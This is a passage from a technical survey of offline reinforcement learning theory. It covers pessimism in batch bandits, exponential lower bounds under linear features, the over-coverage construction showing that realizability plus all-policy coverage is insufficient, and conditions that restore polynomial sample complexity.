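Whether the minimax criterion favours pessimism depends on the family of problems. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) fix the number of records $n_i$ of each action in a bandit and let the true average rewards be anything between 0 and 1. They study rules that pick the action with the highest value of $\hat r_i+\alpha/\sqrt{n_i}$, where $\hat r_i$ is the action's average reward in the data. A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy and a positive value makes it optimistic. Within a suitable range of $\alpha$,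 every such rule, pessimistic or not, is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

The inequalities for the three rules explain why. The guarantees $2u_c$, $u_c+u_g$ and $2u_o$ are all at most twice the largest uncertainty of any action, which is of order $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ up to a logarithm, where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest count. No rule can have a better worst case than order $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, because the family includes problems in which the least observed action is the best one and problems in which it isn't, so the two-world argument applies to that action. Its uncertainty alone therefore determines the worst case. In the example with 900 rare actions, some have only one record or none, so every rule has constant regret in the worst case over all possible rewards, and the greedy rule's loss of 1/4 is of the same order.

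On the original two-world problem, the pessimistic rule has higher worst-case regret than the greedy rule. With 9,900 records of $a$, 100 of $b$ and $\delta=0.05$, the uncertainty of $b$ is 0.148, and the pessimistic rule picks $b$ only if at least 64 of its 100 records are successes. If the true rate of $b$ is 0.6, the pessimistic rule usually stays with $a$, and its regret is about 0.075. The greedy rule's regret is never much above 0.0085 on these worlds. Both regrets shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, up to a logarithm for pessimism, so they are equal under a criterion that ignores constants and logarithms.

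The ranking changes once the family contains only problems whose best action makes up at least a fraction $1/C$ of the data. Then $u_c$ is small for the best action, so the pessimistic guarantee is small on every problem in the family. The other actions can still be arbitrarily rare. Suppose the best action $a$ has mean reward 1/2, and another action $b$ has mean reward 1/4 and appears about once in the whole dataset. In about 11% of such datasets, more than half of the records of $b$ are successes, so the greedy rule picks $b$, and its regret is about 0.03 however large $n$ is. With hundreds of rare actions, the greedy rule's regret approaches 1/4. An optimistic rule picks the rare action almost every time. Optimism does well on problems where the data cover all the bad actions and contain very few records of the good ones, but this family excludes those problems.

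Xiao and colleagues consider datasets in which a uniformly random subset of the actions has plentiful data and each of the other actions has one record. If five of ten actions are well observed, the pessimistic rule has a smaller upper bound on regret than the optimistic rule with probability at least 99.6%. This result compares bounds rather than actual regret, but their simulations agreed with it. With two actions, each rule did best on half of the random problems, and the share on which pessimism did best approached one as the number of actions grew. The uniform choice of subset matters because the policies that collect real data seldom neglect actions at random.

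A finer criterion compares an algorithm's regret on each problem with the lowest regret that any minimax-optimal algorithm achieves on that problem. A similar criterion works well for online bandits, but Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm stays within a constant factor of this lowest regret on every problem. Their proof uses two actions and rules with a built-in bias toward one of them. A rule with a moderate bias is still minimax optimal, and its errors become exponentially rarer on problems where the action it favours is better. A single algorithm cannot be biased toward both actions, so it cannot match the best rule on every problem.

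The paper describes the resulting gap as arbitrarily larger regret, which is true of the ratio. But in the problems used for the proof, the two averages differ by at least 1/2, and with 100 records of the rarer action, even a rule that favors neither action errs with probability below one in a million. The theorem rules out a definition of optimality but does not show a serious loss.

Their remaining proposal divides the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value when that action is already known. On this scale the pessimistic rule is within a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln n}$ of the best possible, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be worse than the best possible by an unbounded factor. The result restates $2u_c$ as a criterion, and they present it as a characterization of pessimism. Anyone who adopts this weighting has already decided to excuse failure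 on problems where the data rarely show the best action.

Pessimism is not always the strongest rule, even when the data cover the best action. For $C<2$, picking the most frequent action has exponentially small regret. The pessimistic rule turns into this rule as its penalty on rare actions grows, and into greedy choice as the penalty falls to zero. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that no setting of the penalty is right for both $C<2$ and larger $C$. To get the exponential rate at $C=1.5$, the penalty has to grow as a power of $n$, but at $C=6$ a penalty that large makes the regret shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$.

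## Why well-spread features do not replace coverage of states

A tabular learner knows nothing about a state-action pair that the data never contain. A learner that assumes a simple form for the value function may do better, because records from one state then carry information about others. The simplest such form is linear. Each state-action pair has a known feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ numbers, which a person may have designed or a trained neural network may supply, and

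$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$$

for an unknown parameter vector $\theta$. With $d=8$ the learner has to find eight numbers, however many states there are.

Linear regression suggests that data would be enough if their features covered every direction. The smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix $\Lambda=\mathbb E_\mu[\phi\phi^\top]$ measures how well the data cover the direction they cover least. If the features are scaled so that no vector is longer than 1, the $d$ eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so the smallest is at most $1/d$. Feature coverage means that the smallest eigenvalue is not far below $1/d$.

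Suppose each record contained a noisy measurement of the value itself. With the best possible feature coverage, $n$ records would be enough to estimate the value at any feature vector to within about $\sqrt{d/n}$ (about 0.03 for $d=8$ and $n=10{,}000$), even in states that don't appear in the data. In a one-step problem the rewards are such measurements, so realizability and feature coverage suffice. Feature coverage looks much easier to get than state coverage, because $d$ well-chosen state-action pairs can provide it even when there are millions of states.

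### A Bellman equation that every parameter solves

With more than one step, a record no longer measures a state's value, because the Bellman equation only relates that value to the value of the next state. *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) uses this fact to build a two-state counterexample. State 1 leads to state 2 without a reward. State 2 leads back to itself and gives reward $r$ at every step. There is only one action, and the feature is a single number, $\gamma$ in state 1 and 1 in state 2. State 2 has value $r/(1-\gamma)$ and state 1 has $\gamma$ times that value, so the value function is linear in the feature with $\theta=r/(1-\gamma)$.

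Now let all the data come from state 1. Every record shows a reward of 0 and a move to state 2, and its Bellman equation is

$$\gamma\,\theta\;=\;0+\gamma\cdot(1\cdot\theta).$$

Both sides of the equation are $\gamma\theta$, so every $\theta$ solves it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, then $\theta$ can be anything from 0 to 100, and adding more records does not narrow the range. Feature coverage is still almost perfect, because the covariance matrix is the single number $\gamma^2\approx0.98$, close to its maximum of 1.

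To turn this into a decision problem, Amortila and colleagues add a second action in state 1 that leads to a third state, where the reward is $r'$ at every step. Each action has its own direction in a two-dimensional feature space, and the data include both actions in state 1. In one world $r=1$ and $r'=0$, and in the other $r=0$ and $r'=1$. The data have the same distribution in both worlds, so every algorithm has a regret of at least half the best return in at least one of them. For $\gamma=0.99$, that is 49.5 out of 99.

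Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, gives a useful way to see what went wrong. For a record with a known next state $s'$ and next action $a'$, the Bellman equation rearranges to

$$\big(\phi(s,a)-\gamma\,\phi(s',a')\big)^\top\theta\;=\;r(s,a).$$

The record therefore measures $\theta$ along the difference $\phi(s,a)-\gamma\phi(s',a')$, which Zanette calls the effective feature vector. These differences can fail to span every direction even when the features do. In the two-state example, the difference is $\gamma-\gamma=0$. Least-squares temporal difference learning solved the earlier two-state process, where repeated regression diverged, but here it would have to divide by zero.

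The data in this example contain no records from state 2, where a process that starts in state 1 spends 99% of its discounted time, so coverage of states fails completely. The linear form was supposed to make up for such gaps.

### A small error that doubles at every step

This construction does not carry over directly to a finite horizon. The last step has no next state, so its rewards are direct measurements of that step's parameter vector. Once the learner knows that vector exactly, it can use the data from the step before to find that step's vector, and so on back to the first step. As Zanette notes, $dH$ well-chosen state-action pairs are enough if the learner sees exact rewards and transitions. A lower bound with a finite horizon and good feature coverage must therefore rely on noise in the rewards or transitions.

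Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved such a bound under two strong assumptions. The $Q$-function of every policy is linear in the features at every step, and the data for each step are drawn independently from a distribution whose feature covariance has smallest eigenvalue $1/d$, the largest possible. Even so, every algorithm needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records on some process to estimate the value of any given policy to within a constant error with probability 0.9.

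When $d=8$, each step has $d/2=4$ ordinary states and one hub state. From an ordinary state, the first action leads to the next step's hub and the second leads to the next step's ordinary state with the same label. From a hub, both actions lead to the next hub. The process starts in the first hub, so every policy visits only hubs. The data contain transitions from each ordinary state under each action, all equally often, and none from a hub.

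Each of the eight combinations of ordinary state and action has its own coordinate, so the data are spread evenly over all eight directions. A hub's feature vector has length 1 and is half the sum of the four coordinate vectors for the first action. A linear function that assigns the value $v$ to each of those four vectors must therefore assign the hub $\tfrac12\cdot4v=2v$. For general $d$, the factor of 2 becomes $\sqrt{d/2}$.

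The rewards produce this doubling. Ordinary states give no reward until the last step, where the reward is 1 or $-1$ with mean $r_0$. Each hub's reward makes its value twice that of an ordinary state at the same step. Taking the first action in an ordinary state leads to the next hub without a reward, so it has the same value as that hub. Each hub therefore has twice the value of the next one. The last hub has value $2r_0$, the one before it $4r_0$, and the first one $2^Hr_0$.

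In one world $r_0=0$ and the first hub has value 0, while in the other $r_0=2^{-H}$ and it has value 1. Even a learner that knows everything else can tell the worlds apart only from the rewards recorded at the last step. With $H=20$, the mean of these rewards is either zero or about one in a million, and telling these apart takes on the order of $4^{20}$ records, about a trillion.

The usual algorithm for this task is least-squares policy evaluation, the counterpart of fitted Q-iteration for a given policy. It works backwards from the last step. With a million records per step, each coordinate gets 125,000, so the fitted values at step 20 are off by about $1/\sqrt{125{,}000}\approx0.0028$. The error in the hub's estimate is half the sum of four independent errors, which is again about 0.0028. At step 19 the first action leads from all four ordinary states to that hub, so all four have the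 same error. Half the sum of four equal errors is twice each one, so the error in the hub's estimate doubles at step 19 and again at each earlier step.

| Step | Hub's value if $r_0=2^{-20}$ | Typical error of its estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0000019 | 0.0028 |
| 19 | 0.0000038 | 0.0057 |
| 15 | 0.000061 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 93 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,483 |

Wang and colleagues call this geometric error amplification. Earlier analyses had similar factors in their upper bounds, but those could have been artefacts of the proofs. The estimates in the table are unbiased, but their variance grows exponentially with the horizon. Capping an estimate of 1,483 at the largest possible return would not help to distinguish the two worlds, and the theorem applies to every other estimator as well.

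The bound applies to estimating the value of a given policy, but a simple addition extends it to choosing a policy. Suppose the learner first chooses between a guaranteed reward of 1/2 and entering the process, which is worth either 0 or 1. With far fewer than $(d/2)^H$ records, the learner cannot tell which choice is better, and its regret is at least about 1/4 in one of the worlds.

No single policy could have produced the data in this construction, because a trajectory that starts in a hub never reaches an ordinary state. Wang and colleagues therefore give a second construction in which a fixed policy generates all the data, transitions are random and only the last step gives a reward. The lower bound is still exponential in the horizon, but now only the target policy has a linear value function and only that policy is hard to evaluate. The bound could not hold for every policy, because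 a learner can always evaluate the policy that produced its data by averaging the returns.

The first construction has only 100 states when $H=20$ and $d=8$. The reward at the first hub is 1/2 in one world and 0 in the other, so a single record from that hub would be enough to tell the worlds apart. Chen and Jiang had asked whether realizability suffices when the data cover the state-action pairs that policies visit. Wang and colleagues present their theorem as work on that question, but they replace coverage of state-action pairs with a requirement on features, which they consider more natural for linear functions. The theorem shows that realizability does not suffice under the feature requirement, but it leaves the original question open.

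### The exponent in discounted problems

The two-state example had one small imperfection, an eigenvalue of $\gamma^2/d$ where the maximum is $1/d$. Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett (2021), in *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, asked what happens in between. They let the smallest eigenvalue be $q/d$ for any $q$ from $\gamma^2$ to 1 and assume $d\gamma^2>1$, which for $\gamma=0.99$ holds as soon as there are two features. To evaluate a policy to within $\varepsilon$, a learner then needs at least on the order of

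$$\frac{d}{\gamma^2(q-\gamma^2)\,\varepsilon^2}\,\exp\!\big(\Theta(d\gamma^2)\big)$$

records, where $\Theta(d\gamma^2)$ stands for a quantity proportional to $d\gamma^2$. At $q=\gamma^2$ the expression is infinite, as in the two-state example. At $q=1$ it is finite but exponential in the number of features.

The hard problem combines both mechanisms. Some records have Bellman equations that hold for every parameter, and their share falls from all of the data at $q=\gamma^2$ to none at $q=1$. The other records come from levels of $m$ ordinary states with hubs that the data omit, and each level multiplies the error by $\gamma\sqrt m$. A discounted problem uses the same $\theta$ at every time step, so each level needs its own $m$ coordinates, and $d$ features allow only $d/m$ levels. The exponent therefore contains the dimension and not the horizon. With $\gamma=0.99$, $m=3$ and $d=60$, there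 are 20 levels, which multiply the required number of records by $(m\gamma^2)^{20}$, about 2.3 billion.

In the discounted case, a construction with one feature and two states can't be solved even with infinite data, whereas infinite data would solve the finite-horizon construction. This difference is hard to reconcile with the common practice of treating $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the discounted counterpart of $H$. In their 2020 note, Amortila and colleagues left open whether it reflects a fundamental difference between the settings.

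### The best data distribution fixed in advance

All the hard problems so far have few states, and Zanette points out that sampling every state-action pair equally often would solve them. His own theorem rules out this remedy. In its setting, before any data arrive, a helper who knows the algorithm and the whole family of problems picks the state-action pairs to observe. The learner then sees the exact reward and transition probabilities at each chosen pair, as if it had infinitely many records there.

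In the hard family, each action is a point $a$ in the $d$-dimensional unit ball with no negative coordinates. One additional action, available only at the start, gives a reward of 1/2 and ends the episode. Each problem has a hidden unit vector $w$. Action $a$ leads to an intermediate state with probability $\min(a^\top w/\gamma,\,1)$, where the same points are available again, and otherwise ends the episode. These actions always give zero reward in the bad world, while in the good world they give a reward of $\max(a^\top w-\gamma,\,0)$, which is positive only in a small cap around $w$. For $\gamma=0.99$, an action of length 1 lies in the cap only if it is within about 8 degrees of $w$.

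The best policy's value of action $a$ is $a^\top w$ in the good world and 0 in the bad one, so $Q^\star$ is linear in both. For actions outside the cap, the two worlds have the same rewards and transitions. Both value functions solve the Bellman equation there, since the good world's function gives

$$0+\gamma\cdot\frac{a^\top w}{\gamma}\cdot1\;=\;a^\top w,$$

where the 1 is the value of the intermediate state. If the data miss the cap, the learner cannot choose between the certain 1/2 and an action that is worth either 1 or 0, so its regret is at least 1/4 in one of the worlds.

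The helper does not know $w$, so it would have to place an action in every possible cap. Zanette summarizes the required number of actions as roughly $(1/(1-\gamma))^d$. His explicit lower bound is smaller, with an exponent of $(d-1)/2$, but it still exceeds ten trillion for $\gamma=0.99$ and $d=21$.

An online learner can find the answer in $d+1$ one-step episodes with exact feedback. It works out $w$ from the transition probabilities of $d$ suitable actions, then tries $w$ itself to see whether it yields a reward. An offline learner can work out $w$ from the same records but cannot try it. The theorem is therefore the strongest evidence of the four that fixed data can be worse than adaptive data.

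This bound is weaker evidence about coverage. The family has infinitely many actions, and the ball contains exponentially many separate caps. Any data distribution gives some cap an exponentially small share, so the best policy's coverage coefficient is exponentially large on the problem corresponding to that cap. The bound is therefore consistent with a sample size polynomial in the coverage coefficient. In the other three constructions, the data omit states that the evaluated policy visits, so its coefficient is infinite. None of the four constructions shows whether a learner can succeed when the coefficient is small for every policy.

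### Conditions that restore polynomial rates

The first remedy is data that resemble what the target policy would produce. Let $\Lambda_h$ be the feature covariance of the data at step $h$, and let $\bar\Lambda_h$ be the covariance one obtains by taking the data from the step before, moving one step ahead and letting the target policy pick the action. The low-distribution-shift condition of Wang and colleagues is $\bar\Lambda_h\preceq C_h\Lambda_h$, which means that $\bar\Lambda_h$ is at most $C_h$ times as large as $\Lambda_h$ in every direction. (For the first step, $\bar\Lambda_1$ comes from the starting state.) With $N$ records per step, the squared error of least-squares policy evaluation is then, with probability $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

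$$\Big(\prod_{h=1}^{H}C_h\Big)\,dH^5\sqrt{\frac{d\log(dH/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The upper bound depends on the product of the coefficients $C_h$ over all steps. Over 20 steps, $C_h=1.1$ gives a factor of about 7, while $C_h=2$ gives about a million. In the hub example, a policy that always takes the first action has $C_h=5$ at every step after the first. Perfect feature coverage guarantees only $C_h\le d$. Chen and colleagues point out that the upper bound is itself exponential in the horizon when the coefficients are of order $d$.

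The discounted version of the condition requires a single constant $C<1/\gamma^2$. Each round of regression then multiplies the previous error by at most about $\gamma\sqrt C$, which is below 1, so earlier errors shrink with each round. If the length of $\theta$ is at most of order $\sqrt d$, about $d^2/\varepsilon^4$ records suffice, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on $\gamma$ and $C$. For $\gamma=0.99$, the limit on $C$ is about 1.02. Data from the target policy's own long-run distribution have $C=1$, because one more step leaves that distribution unchanged, but the limit leaves little room for other distributions.

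The hub example violates policy completeness, which is Bellman completeness of the linear functions under the target policy's update. Suppose the learner's estimate for the next hub is $u$. The true update gives the value $u$ to an ordinary state with the first action and $\rho+u$ to the current hub, where $\rho$ is the hub's reward. A linear function can match both values only if the second is twice the first, so $u$ must equal $\rho$, which holds only when $u$ is the next hub's true value. An error in $u$ would pass through the true update unchanged, but the linear fit doubles it. Under completeness, the fit can match the true update, which averages over next states and so never enlarges an error. The errors of the separate regressions then add up over the steps instead of multiplying, and with feature coverage the required sample size is polynomial in $H$, $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

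Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, bring these cases under one quantity for discounted problems. Let $B$ be the matrix that best predicts the next feature vector from the current one by linear regression on the data. Start from the average initial feature vector $\phi_0$, apply $B$ again and again, and add up the results with discount weights:

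$$\nu=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^tB^t\phi_0,\qquad C_\phi=\nu^\top\Lambda^{-1}\nu.$$

The quantity $C_\phi$ is called the feature-dynamics coverage. For large $n$, the error of the least-squares temporal difference method is at most of order $\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{C_\phi/n}$, ignoring its dependence on the confidence level, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. This bound requires only that the target policy's value function is linear in the features and that the method's system of equations is invertible.

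In the two-state example, regression on the data predicts that the feature grows from $\gamma$ to 1, so $B=1/\gamma$. This growth exactly cancels the discount, so the sum diverges. When the class is complete, $B$ predicts the next features exactly on average, and $\nu$ is the average feature vector that the policy actually encounters. With a separate feature for every state-action pair, $C_\phi$ reduces to the average squared ratio of occupancy to data, a less strict version of the coverage coefficient. Low distribution shift and on-policy sampling are also special cases.

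A second form of the bound uses a version of $C_\phi$ that the learner can compute from its dataset, but adds a factor of $d$ under the square root. Computing this version would have shown that the two-state data were useless. However, the guarantee is for one given policy, and a learner choosing among many policies would need it for the ones it compares.

The remaining remedy is to cover the state-action pairs themselves. *A Tutorial* (2025), a survey of offline theory, lists a result by Tkachuk and colleagues with regret of order $C^2d^2H^{7/2}/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms. The result assumes all-policy coverage, data collected by running a policy, and a linear $Q$-function for every policy. Foster and colleagues proved that even all-policy coverage can be insufficient if only $Q^\star$ is realizable.

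## Why covering every reachable state can still be insufficient

In 2019, Chen and Jiang conjectured that no algorithm can be sample-efficient if it assumes only all-policy coverage and a function class that contains $Q^\star$. The linear lower bounds did not settle this because the data in all of them miss some reachable states. Foster and colleagues proved the conjecture two years later, using problems in which the data cover every reachable state and the class contains only two functions.

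A learner that relies on realizability would naturally look for the candidate that best satisfies the Bellman equation. It could score each function $f$ by its average squared gap from the target $r+\gamma\max_{a'}f(s',a')$. Chen and Jiang show that the expected score is

$$\mathbb E_\mu\big[(f-\mathcal T f)^2\big]\;+\;\gamma^2\,\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{s'}\big(\max_{a'}f(s',a')\big)\Big].$$

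The first term is the squared Bellman error, which is zero for $Q^\star$. The second depends on how much the value of the next state varies by chance, so a wrong function whose values vary little can score lower than $Q^\star$. If every action has only one possible next state, the second term is zero. Foster and colleagues point out that the lowest score then identifies a good function under coverage and realizability alone, so any hard family must have random transitions. With two records from the same state and action, the learner could estimate the variance and subtract it. But in a very large state space, most state-action pairs appear at most once.

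### A hidden subset of states

The hard problems have one real decision, made at the start. Action 1 leads to a state $W$ with a known reward. There are also $M$ intermediate states, which could be detailed medical profiles, and action 2 leads to one drawn uniformly from a hidden subset of them. Foster and colleagues call the states in this subset planted and the rest unplanted.

A planted state leads to $X$ with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to $Y$. An unplanted state leads to $Z$ with probability $\beta$ and otherwise to $Y$. The reward is 1 at $X$, 0 at $Y$ and $\alpha/\beta$ at $Z$. The original construction uses discounting and repeats the final rewards forever, but a three-step version without discounting works the same way and has simpler numbers. The learner is given that the problem comes from one of two worlds, each containing a separate problem for every possible hidden subset.

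| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted share of the intermediate states | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| $\alpha$, probability that a planted state leads to $X$ | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| $\beta$, probability that an unplanted state leads to $Z$ | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward at $Z$ | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of action 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Value of action 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Frequency of $X$ after a random intermediate state | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 | 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 |
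| Frequency of $Z$ | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 | 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 |
| Frequency of $Y$ | 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2 | 1/8 + 3/8 = 1/2 |

Action 1 is best in World 1 and action 2 is best in World 2. Half of the records begin in an intermediate state, drawn uniformly from all the planted and unplanted ones. One record in eight begins in the start state, and three in eight begin in $W$, $X$ or $Y$. Both actions appear equally often in each of these states. No record begins in $Z$, so the learner sees transitions into $Z$ but never its reward. The other rewards and the next-state frequencies are the same in both worlds.

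The two-function class is realizable because the hidden subset has no effect on values. An unplanted state leads to a reward of $\alpha/\beta$ with probability $\beta$, so its value is $\alpha$, the same as a planted state's. Later actions make no difference, so all policies have the same $Q$-function. Therefore $f_1$ is the $Q$-function for every problem in World 1, and $f_2$ is the $Q$-function for every problem in World 2. With 1,000 intermediate states, World 1 has about $10^{299}$ problems.

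Both functions also satisfy the Bellman equation on average over the intermediate records. The function $f_1$ gives the intermediate states a value of 1/4, and its average value at the next state is $\tfrac18\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac38\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac14$. For $f_2$, the value is 1/2 and the average is $\tfrac18+\tfrac38=\tfrac12$. With enough records for these averages to converge, fitted Q-iteration returns whichever function it started from, in either world.

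In World 1, $f_2$ is nevertheless wrong at every intermediate state. Its Bellman update is 1/4 at planted states and 3/4 at unplanted ones, while $f_2$ assigns 1/2 to both. These errors cancel on average, and a learner can detect them only if it can tell planted states from unplanted ones.

Coverage holds because, at every step, any policy visits a state-action pair with probability at most 16 times that pair's share of the data. Each pair at the start, $W$, $X$ and $Y$ has a share of 1/16, so the bound holds there even if a policy visits the pair with probability 1. Each action in each intermediate state has a share of $1/(4M)$, and a policy visits that pair with probability at most $4/M$. The data don't need to cover $Z$, because no policy can reach it.

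### How many records the learner needs

The dataset does contain some information about the hidden subset. A record of action 2 at the start shows a planted state as the next state. If another record begins in that state, the learner can see whether it leads to $X$, and a few dozen such matches would be enough to estimate $\alpha$. But among $n$ records the expected number of matches is only about

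$$\frac{n}{16}\cdot\frac n2\cdot\frac1M=\frac{n^2}{32M}.$$

With a trillion intermediate states and a million records, that is 0.03. The other useful clues also require some intermediate state to appear at least twice.

The proof makes this precise by drawing the hidden subset at random in each world and comparing the distributions of the resulting datasets. Foster and colleagues bound the distance of each distribution from a third, auxiliary one and conclude that the total variation distance between the two worlds is at most 1/2 as long as

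$$n\ \le\ \frac{(S-5)^{1/3}}{20},$$

where $S=M+5$ is the total number of states. A wrong first action costs 1/8, so by the two-world argument every algorithm has regret of at least $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac1{32}$ on some problem. In the discounted version, regret is at least a constant times $1/(1-\gamma)$.

With a trillion states, the theorem applies to datasets of up to about 500 records. Counting matches suggests that this family requires about $\sqrt S$ records, or roughly a million. The difference does not affect the conjecture, because both numbers grow without limit as $S$ increases, while the coverage coefficient stays at 16, the class has two functions and the horizon is three steps.

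### Data that cover too much

If the intermediate records came only from planted states, the problem would be easy. Among 100 such records, about 25 would lead to $X$ in World 1 and about 50 in World 2, so a cutoff halfway between these counts would give the wrong answer less than 1% of the time. An online learner could get the same information by taking action 2 in 100 episodes.

Foster and colleagues call the cause over-coverage. The data include states that no policy reaches, and these states hide the one probability that matters. The coverage coefficient barely reflects the added difficulty. Adding the unplanted states raises the largest ratio at the intermediate states only from 4 to 16, but it raises the number of records needed from about 100 to a number that grows with $S$. Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, had already noticed that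 over-coverage can mislead particular algorithms. Pooling records could cause this problem in practice, for example if a hospital adds outside records of patients in conditions that none of its own treatment decisions would lead to.

One objection is that no policy acting in the process could have generated such data. Making the unplanted states reachable does not by itself answer this objection, because $Z$ then becomes reachable too. All-policy coverage would then require records from $Z$, and a single record would reveal whether its reward is 1/3 or 1.

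Foster and colleagues therefore put several layers of intermediate states between the start and $Z$. Unplanted states in one layer lead to planted states in the next, and only the last layer leads to $Z$. Action 2 leads to layer $l$ with probability proportional to $2^{-l}$, so with $L$ layers any policy reaches $Z$ with probability of order $2^{-L}$. The data can then cover $Z$ adequately but almost never include it. Without seeing the reward at $Z$, the learner cannot identify the planted states in the last layer, which it needs to identify those in the layer before, and so on back to the start. This construction uses a weaker form of over-coverage, in which policies can reach the confusing states but the data contain too many of them.

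Every algorithm has constant regret on some layered problem unless its dataset has at least on the order of

$$\min\Big\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\ 2^{C/32},\ 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\Big\}$$

records. The bound is weak for small $C$: at $C=64$, the smallest value the theorem allows, the middle term is only 4. It reaches a million at $C=640$, and the last term does so at an effective horizon of 20. The bound still rules out any guarantee polynomial in both quantities and independent of $S$.

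### What the positive results add

**Bellman completeness.** With a complete class, Chen and Jiang prove that fitted Q-iteration, run for enough rounds, has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest possible return with probability $1-\delta$, given on the order of

$$\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}$$

records. In the hidden-subset family, a complete class would have to contain the update of $f_2$ in World 1, which is 1/4 on the planted states and 3/4 elsewhere. Since the planted states can be any half of the intermediate ones, the class needs a separate function for each possible subset. With 1,000 intermediate states, $\ln|\mathcal F|$ is then at least about 690, and it grows in proportion to $S$. The guarantee still holds, but the required dataset also grows with $S$.

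A class of transition models has the same drawback here, because it must also include a separate model for each subset. In general, though, Chen and Jiang prove that realizability alone is enough for methods that search a class of models. The proof of their conjecture therefore establishes a difference between learning a model and learning a value function.

**Pushforward coverage.** Xie and Jiang keep the weak assumption about the class and strengthen the one about the data. They require

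$$\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{\mu(s')}\ \le\ C\qquad\text{for all } s,a,s'.$$

The data must then cover every state that any action can lead to, including actions taken in states that no policy reaches. The hidden-subset data violate this requirement because unplanted states lead to $Z$ and no record begins at $Z$. If the data covered $Z$, the reward there would answer the question.

Batch Value-Function Tournament (BVFT) compares the candidate functions in pairs. For each pair, it groups states together if each function assigns them nearly equal values. It then treats each group as one state and tests the Bellman equation in the resulting small table. BVFT goes through the whole function class, so it is too slow for training when the class is large.

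Grouping also gives a more general account of when learning is possible. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*, Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) study how to estimate the value of a given policy, and they measure coverage in the grouped process. In the hidden-subset example, all intermediate states belong to one group, which leads to $Z$ with probability 3/8. Because the data omit $Z$, the grouped process has an infinite coverage coefficient, although the original coefficient is 16. Jia and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that both grow with the grouped coefficient. Pushforward coverage keeps this coefficient small because every transition between groups is an average of transitions between individual states.

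**A class of density ratios.** Other methods search a second class of functions, which must contain the ratio $w=d^\pi/\mu$ for the relevant policy. This ratio turns an average over the data into an average over the policy's own visits:

$$\mathbb E_\mu\big[w\,(f-\mathcal T f)\big]=\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\big[f-\mathcal T f\big].$$

The left-hand side has no square, so there is no variance term to subtract and the learner can estimate it from single records. In World 1, the ratio for the policy that takes action 2 is zero on the unplanted states, so their errors under $f_2$ drop out and can no longer cancel those of the planted states. But a class that contains this ratio for every possible problem again needs a function for each subset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses density ratios to weaken the data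 assumption as well, so that the data need to cover only one good policy.

The learner can also do without these conditions if it can restart the process from the states in the data, which a fixed dataset does not allow. Foster and colleagues note that all-policy coverage is then enough if the class contains every policy's $Q$-function. In the example, the learner could take action 2, restart from the planted state it reaches and see how often that state leads to $X$.

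### When whole trajectories help

Whole trajectories would also let the learner solve the hidden-subset problem. Every episode that begins with action 2 passes through a planted state and includes what happens afterward, so the learner can average the final rewards of those episodes. Foster and colleagues asked whether trajectories remove the difficulty in general. Their layered construction doesn't settle this, because its data come only from the first two steps of an episode.

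Jia and colleagues answered no for evaluating a given policy. In the same year, *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024) answered yes for choosing a policy. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2025) then extended the positive answer to evaluation, so the difference in task does not explain the disagreement. The table omits constants and logarithms.

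| Result | Task | What the class must contain | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Evaluate a policy | The $Q$-function of that policy | At least exponential in $H$ |
| Tkachuk and colleagues, 2024 | Choose a policy | The $Q$-function of every policy, linear in $d$ features | $C^4H^7d^4/\varepsilon^2$ suffice |
| Tkachuk and colleagues, 2025 | Choose a policy | The same | $C^3H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$ suffice |
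| Tkachuk and colleagues, 2025 | Evaluate a policy, with a known data policy | The same | $C^5H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$ suffice |

The results differ in which $Q$-functions the class must contain. Jia and colleagues start from a process with three kinds of state at each step, $A$, $B$ and $C$. The evaluated policy always takes the first action, which leads from $A$ to $B$, from $B$ to $C$, and from $C$ to $C$. From $A$ or $B$, the second action leads to the same kind of state with probability 1/2 and otherwise to $C$. The data policy takes the first action with probability $1/H^2$, and $A$ is much more common in the data than $B$. The function class gives $A$ and $B$ the same values, and each kind contains too many individual states for the learner to tell $A$ from $B$ by recognizing them.

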